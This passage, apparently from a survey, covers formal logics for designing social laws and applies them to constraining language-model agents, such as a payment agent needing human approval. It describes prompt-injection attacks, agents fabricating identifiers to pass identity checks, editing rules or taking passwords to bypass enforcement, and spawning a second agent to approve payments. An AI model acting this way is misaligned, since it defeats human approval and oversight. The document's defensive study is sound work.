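The formula doesn't guarantee delivery, since r2 can pull left forever. To guarantee it, the designer can also revoke r2's left move in the salon, so that both robots have to go right. The revocation must come after the grant. If it comes first, it has no effect because left is r2's only action, and the grant then leaves r2 with both moves.

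ATL-D also covers the earlier kinds of law. For the trains, β1 becomes

[waitingE ∧ ¬awayW : move → {E}, inE ∧ waitingW : move → {W}]⁻,

and it is effective for φ exactly when ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□φ is true after this update. Galimullin and colleagues prove that any constraint can be written this way if each state has a label of its own. For a basic SLAM law, the update revokes each action wherever the law's condition for it is false. They also prove that granting and revoking cannot replace each other, as each can distinguish models that the other cannot. Finding a short update is NP-complete, as with other laws.

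### When agents cannot see the whole state

To model partial knowledge, the designer specifies which states each agent cannot tell apart. An agent must have the same actions in any two such states, since otherwise it could tell them apart by its options. A strategy is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in states that the agent cannot tell apart. ATEL-D, the version of ATL-D for partial knowledge, allows only uniform strategies. It also adds the formula K_a φ, "a knows that φ", which is true if φ holds in every state that a cannot tell apart from the actual one.

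An agent can have a winning strategy without knowing it. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) gives an example in which a runner moves along the edges of a graph towards a goal, and after each move a demon permanently deletes an edge. The graph is a line from v to u to the goal, and the runner sees only how many edges leave its position. A runner that starts at u can win with its next move, but it cannot be sure of this because v also has one outgoing edge. A runner that starts at v loses, because the demon deletes the edge from u to the goal as soon as the runner reaches u.

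The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ could require a strategy that works from the actual state or, more strictly, from every state that the members of A consider possible. As written, Galimullin and colleagues' definition follows only the paths from the actual state, but their example needs the stricter reading. In it, robot r1 detects only the strong Wi-Fi in Bob's room, so it cannot tell the salon from the balcony. Robot r2 has only a temperature sensor, so it cannot tell the salon from Bob's room. Suppose r2 may go right everywhere. From the salon, the uniform strategy "always go right" gets the tank to Bob in one step, which is enough for the robots to have this ability on the looser reading. They lack it on the stricter one because, for all r1 knows, they are on the balcony, where they would have to go left.

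A conditional grant can remove this uncertainty. In ATEL-D, an update [φ : α → A, B]⁺ or [φ : α → A, B]⁻ changes which actions the agents in A have, and everyone in A and B learns whether φ is true. If r2 receives the right move only outside Bob's room, it learns that it is in the salon, but r1 still doesn't know. If r2 receives the move only in the salon and r1 is in B, both know where they are and can deliver the tank in one step. Each robot knows beforehand that this update would help, so it could ask an administrator for it.

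### A ban that reveals a secret

Revoking an action can also reveal information. Suppose a safe has two buttons, one that opens it and one that locks it permanently. At the first step, a technician decides which button does which. A robot that cannot see the decision may then press a button or wait.

The designer doesn't want the robot to be able to force the safe open, and without a law it can't. A uniform strategy prescribes the same action whichever button is correct. Pressing either button locks the safe if the other is correct, and waiting changes nothing. Therefore, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩◇open is false at the start.

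Now suppose that, to protect the lock, the designer revokes the left button wherever it would lock the safe:

| Correct button | Robot's actions without the law | Robot's actions with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Left | left, right, wait | left, right, wait |
| Right | left, right, wait | right, wait |

The robot can now tell the two settings apart by checking whether it can press left. It presses left if it can and right if it can't, and the safe opens either way. So the formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩◇open is now true on both readings of ability, although the law only took an action away from the robot.

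With full information, Wu and colleagues' general rule would exclude this, because any strategy the robot could use under the law would also have been available before it. Here the winning strategy wasn't uniform before the law, so the robot couldn't use it. A designer who uses a law to remove a power therefore has to check what the restricted agents can learn from it.

The leak disappears if the condition has the same truth value in all states that the agent cannot distinguish. For example, the designer can revoke the left button under both settings. The robot might still open the safe by pressing right, but it can no longer be sure that this will work. However, the law then also forbids pressing left when doing so would not harm the lock. Bench-Capon advises that agents should be able to tell whether they are complying, which is another reason to use conditions they can already observe.

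In ATEL-D, the agents learn whether φ is true even if the update changes nobody's actions. If A is empty and B contains every agent, the update is a public announcement. Galimullin and colleagues also describe an alternative in which agents learn only what they can infer from their new set of actions. The robot with the safe would learn just as much under this alternative.

### Checking, synthesis and memory

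If strategies are memoryless, checking an ATEL-D formula is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which is no harder than for the same logic without updates. Δ₂ᴾ is the yes-or-no counterpart of FP^NP, the class from the search for optimal laws. For each strategic formula, the algorithm guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the transitions that the strategy never uses, and checks the remaining paths. It must work out the effects of an update before evaluating the formulas that the update applies to.

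The complexity of *finding* an update that achieves a given ATEL-D goal is an open question. If the update's length is at most polynomial in the size of the model, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, because an algorithm can guess the update and then check it. The problem is also at least as hard as checking whether the goal already holds, which is the special case where the designer may change nothing.

These results don't cover agents with memory. With full information, memory makes no difference to what agents can force in ATL, but with partial information it can. Suppose the designer of the safe tries to hide the ban by leaving the left button in place but making it do nothing where it would have locked the safe. Without memory, the robot has to treat both settings alike, so it still cannot force the safe open, but a robot with memory can do so by pressing left first and, if nothing happens, pressing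 right.

Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, gave the first published proof that model checking ATL is undecidable for agents with both partial information and full memory. For any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, they construct a three-agent game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts. Different histories of the same length stand for neighbouring cells of the machine's tape. Because each agent must act the same way in histories it cannot distinguish, its choice for one cell carries over to the next. The two agents can avoid the error only by simulating the machine correctly, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts. The formula being checked is ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩□ok, so the problem is undecidable even for simple safety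 goals.

Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, identify cases that an algorithm can decide. One is hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything that those below it see. The oxygen robots don't meet this condition, because r1 can recognise Bob's room but not the balcony, and r2 can recognise the balcony but not Bob's room. Agents 1 and 2 in Dima and Ţiplea's game don't meet it either, because each sees a fact that the other doesn't. Berthon and colleagues have a similar result for ATL\* with strategy contexts, the language used to synthesise norms with memory, so the synthesis method may extend to some systems with partial information.

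### Redirecting transitions

LAMB, the logic from *Changing the Rules of the Game*, gives every agent the same actions in every state, so a designer cannot grant or revoke them. The designer can instead change where a combination of actions leads, add states, or change which facts are true in a state.

This makes it possible to target one combination of actions. In the train example, three transitions lead to a crash: both trains moving in q5, only E moving in q6, and only W moving in q7. The designer can redirect each of these back to the state it starts from. This makes the crash unreachable and leaves the other 30 transitions unchanged, including the three harmless ones that β1 deletes. In practice, the railway would need equipment that holds the trains in place in these cases. O3 still fails because in q5 W can move whenever E moves and idle whenever E idles, which keeps both trains outside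 the tunnel forever.

New states can represent sanctions. In an example from Galimullin and colleagues, two agents move between two states only when they choose the same action. To fine them for choosing differently, the designer adds a copy of each state, makes the fact "fine" true in the copies, and redirects mismatched choices to them. From there, the agents can still move on by choosing the same action.

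### Changing the model during play

In obstruction logic, by contrast, a player changes the model while the system runs. *Reasoning About Dynamic Game Models Using Obstruction Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and Malvone, 2023) describes a game between a demon and a traveller on a graph whose edges each have a cost. In every round, the demon disables some, but never all, of the edges leaving the traveller's position, with a total cost within a budget n. The traveller then takes a remaining edge, and the disabled edges return. The formula ⟨†n⟩φ means that the demon can make φ true on every path the traveller might take.

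The application is computer security, where the traveller is an attacker and the demon a defender who can temporarily block steps of the attack. In the example, with a budget of 3 per round, the defender can ensure that whenever the attacker gains full control of a server, the defender can then identify the attacker. With a budget of 5, the defender can ensure that the attacker doesn't gain control before being identified.

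Catta and colleagues prove that the demon doesn't need memory. For a formula with a single ⟨†n⟩, its strategy is therefore a fixed list of forbidden transitions, with a limit on their cost in each state. Obstruction logic can express more than such a list when operators are nested, because the demon can then change its strategy once the attacker has gained control.

The demon in *On Angels and Demons* can permanently remove edges anywhere in the graph. Suppose an attacker passes through three states in a row, and the third has four exits, three of which lead to servers the defender wants to protect. If every edge costs 1, a demon that removes edges permanently needs a budget of only 1 per round, because it can remove one of these three exits while the attacker is in each of the three states. A demon whose obstructions last one round needs a budget of 3 when the attacker reaches the third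 state.

The paper also introduces an angel, who adds edges. An angel can give a user a way to leave an error state but cannot make the user leave. In one example, the angel helps an attacker, and a security engineer with a budget of 2 can keep the attacker out of the administrators' module if the angel's budget is 1, but not if it is 2.

| Logic | What it adds to a fixed list of forbidden actions | Cost of checking |
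|---|---|---|
| ATL-D | granting actions, and sequences of grants and revocations | P-complete |
| ATEL-D | what agents learn from a change | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| LAMB | new outcomes for single combinations of actions, new states | P-complete |
| Obstruction logic | temporary obstruction within a budget | P-complete |
| Demon or angel alone | permanent removal or addition during play | PSPACE-complete |
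| Demon and angel together | cooperation or conflict over the model | in EXPSPACE |

EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Permanent changes to the graph make checking harder because the algorithm has to keep track of them. The logic with an angel alone cannot express everything that obstruction logic can, and it is still an open question whether the two logics that include a demon can.

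*Obstruction Alternating-time Temporal Logic* extends obstruction logic by placing a demon among ordinary agents with their own strategic goals. *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2024) adds chance events, and model checking is no harder than for the standard probabilistic version of CTL. *Timed Obstruction Logic* adds real time, which makes model checking PSPACE-complete.

A designer can also analyse a changing model with ordinary ATL by making the changes part of the state. In Gierasimczuk and Thoft's version of the sabotage game, a state records the runner's position, the remaining edges and whose turn it is. They prove that if there is at most one edge from any position to another, the runner can force a win only if it starts at the goal or one edge away. Otherwise, the demon can wait until the runner is next to the goal and then delete the edge between them. But the number of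 states doubles with each edge, so a graph with 10 positions and 30 edges gives about 21 billion states.

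## Whether AI agents can be constrained through their abilities

Developers now let language models act as agents. The model reads a request, picks a tool such as an email program or a bank's payment system, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Such an agent's aims are hard to know, because its behaviour comes from training and text that it reads can redirect it. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or a web page, and the agent may carry it out as if it came from the user.

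A designer can still restrict the agent's abilities, because methods like that of Alechina and colleagues need no information about goals or preferences. The argument has three steps:

1. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true if *any* strategy of A guarantees φ. If a law makes ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ true, no strategy left to A guarantees φ.
2. An agent's goals affect which strategy it follows, but not which strategies it has.
3. Therefore no change in A's goals, whether training or an attacker causes it, lets A force φ.

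φ may still happen even if A cannot force it, so for a serious harm the designer should require ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬φ. Chance also matters, because language models choose partly at random. Probabilistic ATL, which *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk et al., 2025) applies to a research rocket, adds a probability threshold to the coalition operator. A designer can then require that A has no strategy that makes φ happen with a probability of at least 1%, whatever the others do. X's coin tossing in the alarm game would violate this requirement.

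### A payment that needs approval

Suppose an AI agent P handles a company's payments, and a human H has to approve each one. A model of a single payment needs four states:

| State | If P waits | If P asks for approval | If P pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | asked | paid |
| asked | approved if H approves, otherwise asked | – | paid |
| approved | approved | – | paid |
| paid | paid | – | – |

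H can approve or refuse in *asked* and can only wait elsewhere. Without a law, the payment system carries out whatever P sends, so P can force a payment at the first step. The designer wants two formulas to hold in every reachable state:

- Prohibition: (idle ∨ asked) → ¬⟨⟨P⟩⟩◇paid. Before approval, P cannot force a payment.
- Permission: ⟨⟨P,H⟩⟩◇paid. P and H together can get the payment made.

The designer doesn't have to try all 189 reasonable constraints. In *idle*, paying leads straight to *paid*, so the law must forbid it there. The only other route to *paid* goes through *asked*, so the permission requires that the agents can reach *asked*. Paying in *asked* also leads straight to *paid*, so the law must forbid it there too.

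These two bans are enough. For ⟨⟨P⟩⟩◇paid, the ATL algorithm starts with *paid*, adds *approved*, and stops, because H can keep refusing in *asked*. With H in the coalition, it also adds *asked* and *idle*. Under this law, the system can enter *paid* only from *approved*, so no payment happens without approval. H also gains a veto, because ⟨⟨H⟩⟩□¬paid is now true at the start, where it was false without the law.

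A model of several payments also has to record each payment's amount and recipient, or P could get one payment approved and send another. It has to cancel each approval after use as well. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) lists reuse of an approval among the failures its method is meant to prevent.

### A second agent with approval rights

Now suppose P can start a second agent, Q, and the company's settings allow Q to approve payments. A game model has a fixed list of agents, so Q is present from the beginning but can only wait until P starts it. P can start Q in *asked*. From then on, approval by either H or Q is enough, and the law still forbids P from paying before approval.

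| Formula in the starting state | No law | Law, without Q's approval rights | Law, with Q's approval rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬⟨⟨P⟩⟩◇paid | false | true | true |
| ¬⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩◇paid | false | true | **false** |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩□¬paid | false | true | **false** |
| ⟨⟨P,H⟩⟩◇paid | true | true | true |

The prohibition on the coalition {P, Q} fails because P can ask for approval and start Q, Q can approve, and P can then pay. The prohibition on P alone still holds because, in the formal model, Q is an independent agent that might refuse. In practice, P may write Q's instructions, and both may run on the same language model. A designer who checks only what P can do alone will not notice that P and Q can make the payment together.

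Checking whether H has a veto doesn't require guessing who might cooperate with P, because the formula counts everyone except H as a possible opponent. More generally, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. This can happen whenever one capability requires two others at once, so testing each agent separately cannot establish that the whole system is safe.

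In ATL-D, the logic of Galimullin and colleagues, a designer can test the company's setting before anyone uses it. The formula

[asked : approve → {Q}]⁺⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩◇paid

is true under the law, which means that granting Q the right to approve would let P and Q force a payment.

One remedy is a rule that no agent can pass on a right it lacks. P cannot approve payments, so Q couldn't either. Q would also have to inherit P's bans, or Q could make the payment itself. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes such a system for language-model agents. It turns the user's authorisation into a grant that specifies the purpose, the permitted operations, where data may go and how far agents may delegate. Each agent can narrow the grant when it delegates, but cannot add to it. The paper proves that narrowing alone is not enough to stop some attacks. Stopping those requires controls on content as well.

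Permitted actions can add up to a prohibited outcome, so *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines inherited limits with a check of each request against earlier actions. Muruaga proves that the system admits no prohibited combination of actions if the list of restrictions is complete and requests are admitted one at a time. The check took at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of requests on an otherwise idle machine. Across 949 pairs of a task and an attack, it lowered the agents' success at useful tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

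### Rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

Several research groups already restrict what language-model agents can do, without using ATL. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prescribed action, or make the language model re-examine its plan.

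They tested the system on three kinds of agent:

- For agents that write and run code, it caught over 90% of unsafe runs.
- For a household robot, the share of dangerous instructions carried out fell to zero in all ten categories. Without the rules, it had been as high as 79%, for breaking and dropping things. The robot's success at safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- For self-driving cars, every run in the tested scenarios complied with the traffic rules.

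The rules added only milliseconds of delay. However, Wang and colleagues wrote them from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that the system blocks what its rules describe, but are weaker evidence of how it handles risks that nobody has described. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from examples caught 87% of risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

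*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks every tool call by default unless a rule allows it. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can be satisfied, then compares the old rules with the new ones. New rules that allow no additional calls take effect at once, and any others need approval.

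For example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email, including posting a summary of recent messages to a chat. One of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent still posts the summary. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second test.

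Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval. But in the main tests the simulated user approved every expansion, so the low attack rates show how well the language model wrote rules, not what the guarantee adds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the protection depends on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text in a tool's output could loosen the policy. The solver detects such a change, but the approver still has to recognise the attack.

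#### Forbidden calls and abilities

In the terms used for social laws, AgentSpec and Progent provide a constraint without a strategic objective. Their rules determine which calls an agent may make, but do not express which outcomes an agent or group of agents can still force. One can check whether a call complies, but not whether the rules prevent agents from forcing a particular outcome.

This matters when several agents share a system, because restricting one agent can strengthen others. Suppose a second AI agent watches for fraud and can cancel payments. Progent would automatically apply a policy change that stops this agent from cancelling payments, because the new policy allows fewer calls. But the change may give the payment agent a power it lacked.

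Later systems can express rules about sequences of actions:

- *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls while the language model is still generating them. As *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) explains, the rules can also refer to the data that the tools read or change.
- *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a temporal logic that can refer to individual data items and time limits. Its criticism of AgentSpec and Progent is that they have no common formal language for policies that span several steps.
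- *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what the rules assume about the environment from what the agent must guarantee. A rule can also require a later action, which a check that only allows or blocks the current call cannot do.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* comes closest to the synthesis of social laws. It uses supervisory control, an engineering method for computing which actions to disable so that a system stays within its specification. It aims to interfere with the agent as little as possible. In the paper's example, a software agent has to run tests and a security scan and get a human's approval before it releases an update, but a hidden instruction tells it to release it immediately. The paper acknowledges that the method can block an action that comes too early, but not a permitted action whose content includes a secret.

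Like dynamic norms, these rules depend on the past, but they describe courses of events rather than the powers of coalitions. Nobody appears to have synthesised a social law for language-model agents or used ATL to check what such agents can force. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes the same gap for negotiation protocols, where the strategic logics used for older multi-agent systems have not yet been connected to language-model agents. Of the 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 13 use temporal logic, but the survey doesn't list ATL among their languages.

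### From the model to a real agent

The proof about the payment agent concerns a game model. For it to protect a real company, six premises have to hold:

1. The model contains every action that the agent has.
2. The model's transitions are right.
3. Something outside the agent enforces the law.
4. The designer can describe the harm as a condition on states.
5. Useful work stays possible.
6. A computer can find the law, or at least check it.

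#### Listing the actions

An agent that can run program code has more possible actions than anyone can list. It may also find an unexpected use for an ordinary tool. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026), agents tested on airline and retail customer-service tasks made up user identifiers to get past a mandatory identity check.

Shi and colleagues answer that all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through its tool calls. If the system blocks every call that no rule allows, the designer only has to model the allowed ones. This works well for a tool that only sends payments. But if a tool runs arbitrary code, a single permitted call can have countless effects, and the model would have to include them all. An agent can also act through text. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text output, so their rules would not stop P from talking H into approving a bad payment.

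#### Getting the transitions right

Real tools do not always behave as documented, and nobody can predict exactly what a language model will do. The usual solution is to include every possibility in the model of the system. For instance, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a system that treats the language model as a component that may produce any output.

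Whether a coalition formula is true can depend on who controls the uncertain outcomes. Suppose the payment system sometimes lets an unapproved payment through, and the designer models this as the choice of an extra agent, N. Even without a law, ¬⟨⟨P⟩⟩◇paid is then true at the start, because N could block every attempt, although P might succeed on its first try. To check a prohibition, the designer should therefore include N in the coalition. The resulting formula, ¬⟨⟨P,N⟩⟩◇paid, is false, which shows that an unapproved payment is possible. To check a permission, the designer should leave N out of the coalition, so that the formula is true only if P and H can complete the payment even when the system behaves badly.

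Engineers can estimate the transitions of some physical systems from measurements. Kurpiewski and colleagues use flight data on speed, angle and position to model where their rocket might land. Few companies have comparable data on how people respond to an AI agent.

#### Enforcing the law from outside

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) explains that in older multi-agent systems, software enforces norms as external constraints. Language-model agents often receive their norms in a prompt instead, such as an instruction never to cause harm. Such a prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's available actions, so the argument from abilities doesn't apply to it. DelegateGuard, Progent and the other systems above place their checks between the language model and its tools, where the model's output cannot override them.

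The check also needs protection. If the agent can edit the rules file or obtain another program's password, it can bypass the check. A designer can include these routes in the formal model and forbid them, but this only helps if the enforcing software runs where the agent cannot change it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its models had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping, which is evidence that designers overlook some actions and leave gaps in enforcement.

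#### Describing the harm

The payment law prevents unapproved payments, but it can still allow fraud. If H approves a forged invoice, every formula still holds. A law can only refer to facts that the system records, and the system may not record any fact that identifies a harm like deception.

Other harms build up over several steps. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives an example in which each of an agent's actions looks like normal work, so separate checks would probably approve them all. It proposes tracking which data the agent has accessed, which abilities it has used and whether its actions can be undone. A dynamic norm could use the same record to forbid the last step of a harmful sequence.

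Even when the system records the right facts, someone has to write the correct formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a test in which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations of descriptions into a formal planning language had the right meaning. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) addresses translation into strategic logics. A person can check the payment agent's formulas because they are short, but could not check a long list of requirements for a large system.

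#### Leaving room for useful work

Sah's tests are the clearest warning that restrictions can keep agents from completing tasks. The checks stopped up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks. After a blocked action, they recovered in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the complex retail tasks. The tests used two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and more capable agents may recover more often. AgentSpec caused a small loss on safe household tasks, which shows that the loss also depends on the rules and the setting.

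ATL lets the designer require that useful work stays possible, but this guarantees only that a suitable strategy exists, and an agent may still fail to find it. If P keeps trying to pay and never asks for approval, ⟨⟨P,H⟩⟩◇paid remains true while the company's bills go unpaid. The designer therefore has to test the agent under the law as well as check the formula.

### How large a system the tools can handle

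The remaining premise is that a computer can do the work. Checking tools for ATL and related logics include MCMAS, STV and VITAMIN. Galimullin and colleagues list electronic voting, autonomous submarines and smart contracts among the real systems that researchers have checked with these logics. The sizes that such tools can handle vary greatly with the question:

| Task | Method | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
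| Can a coalition reach a target within a fixed number of steps? | ATL*AS, listing each state | nearly 500,000 states | over 27 hours |
| The same | ATL*AS, using sets of states | over 3 million states | under 1.5 hours |
| Is access to a shared resource fair? | MCMAS extended to strategy logic | 257 states | about 17 hours |
| The same | ATL*AS | 257 states | 21 seconds |
| Does a coalition have a short, simple strategy? | NatSTV, exhaustive search | 12 states, coalition of 3 | about 5 minutes |
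| The same | Language model with VITAMIN | 50 states, coalition of 11 | about 3 minutes |

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli measured the first four on a desktop computer. The length of the formula can matter as much as the size of the model. In one series of tests, the running time grew exponentially once the formula contained 12 nested conditions, and the software ran out of resources at 19.

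Their cybersecurity example resembles the problem of containing an AI agent. An attacker tries to take over one of five servers, while two defenders share a limited budget. The tool checked versions with over a million states in less than an hour. It also found the smallest budget that let the defenders guarantee a server wouldn't stay compromised, which was between 10 and 14 units depending on how they responded to suspicious signs. The example has to approximate the defenders' knowledge with levels of suspicion, because they see only part of what happens. Kurpiewski and colleagues explain that partial information is difficult because the number of possible strategies grows exponentially on top of the growth in states, and because in general a tool cannot build a strategy piece by piece.

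For the payment agent, ten independent payments give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combined states, and twenty give about a trillion. As long as the payments don't affect each other, the designer can find a law for one and apply it to all. If they draw on a shared budget, the model has to cover them all together.

#### Letting a language model search

*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a checker to find *natural strategies*, which are short ordered lists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". NatSTV, which searches through the possible lists, ran out of time on a model with 14 states. In the new method, the language model Qwen3-32B proposes a strategy and the checker, VITAMIN, tests it. If the strategy fails, the language model receives an explanation and can try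 again.

The method gave the right outcome on 92% of 1,411 test problems. The checker rejected the proposed strategy in 41 cases. In another 72, the language model proposed no usable strategy, although an ATL check had not ruled one out. These errors cannot lead to a false guarantee, because the method accepts a strategy only after VITAMIN has verified it.

To enforce a prohibition, the designer needs proof that no strategy achieves the forbidden outcome, and a language model's failure to find one doesn't prove this. Aruta and colleagues use an ordinary ATL check to prove it, because if no strategy of any length works, no short strategy works either.

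The same division of labour could help designers find social laws. A language model could propose which actions to forbid, and an ATL checker could accept only effective laws. Because checking a law is easier than finding one, this method might produce laws that exhaustive search would take too long to find. It would not make checking easier for a system too large to write out.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

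Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed more broadly in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. These guarantees would rest on a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. For a social law, the corresponding components are the game model, the objective and the ATL checker. The law has to hold for every strategy left to the agents, so the verifier doesn't need to analyse how the AI system makes decisions.

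In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that formal proofs could at best cover rough approximations of how an AI system behaves in the physical world, and only over short periods. Proving that an AI system's output won't help cause a pandemic, for example, would require a reliable model of biology and of what people will do with the output.

This criticism is strong for open-ended physical and social harms because it is directed at the premises about actions, transitions and the description of harm. Better theorem provers and faster checkers don't answer it. It is much weaker for the payment agent, because the approval record and the payment system are software that the company can design to match the model, and they record the harmful event. The method is therefore most credible where a dangerous action has to pass through a narrow interface that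 the designer controls.

### Restricting abilities and shaping goals

The main alternative is to influence what an agent aims at. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* includes Constitutional AI in this category, a method in which developers write down principles and train the model to follow them. The two approaches protect against different failures:

| Situation | A law on abilities | Well-shaped goals |
|---|---|---|
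| A hidden instruction tells P to pay an attacker at once | blocks the payment | help if P recognises the attack |
| H is about to approve a forged invoice | allows the payment | may lead P to warn H |
| P can start Q with approval rights | helps if the designer has foreseen it | may lead P not to use Q |
| Another company's agent joins the system | applies to it as well | depend on how that company trained it |

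Goals can guide an agent's choice among permitted actions. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into favouring one product over equally valid options. Every tool call is legitimate, so their rules can't prevent the attack. A law could remove the choice, but then the designer would have to decide in advance which product each user should buy. An agent that cares about the user's interests can also respond to a harm that nobody thought to describe.

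A law can protect against an agent whose goals are wrong or are changed by an attacker during a task. The proof that the law works doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in tests, which matters if the agent might behave differently in use. This is a good reason to enforce approval for irreversible actions, such as large payments, even if the agent has always asked for it.

Well-shaped goals can also keep an agent from using a power it has, which a law that deletes actions cannot do, as the emergency brake example showed. Suppose P should be able to pay without H's approval, but only in a real emergency. If the system doesn't reliably record emergencies, the company must either deny P this power or trust P's judgement.
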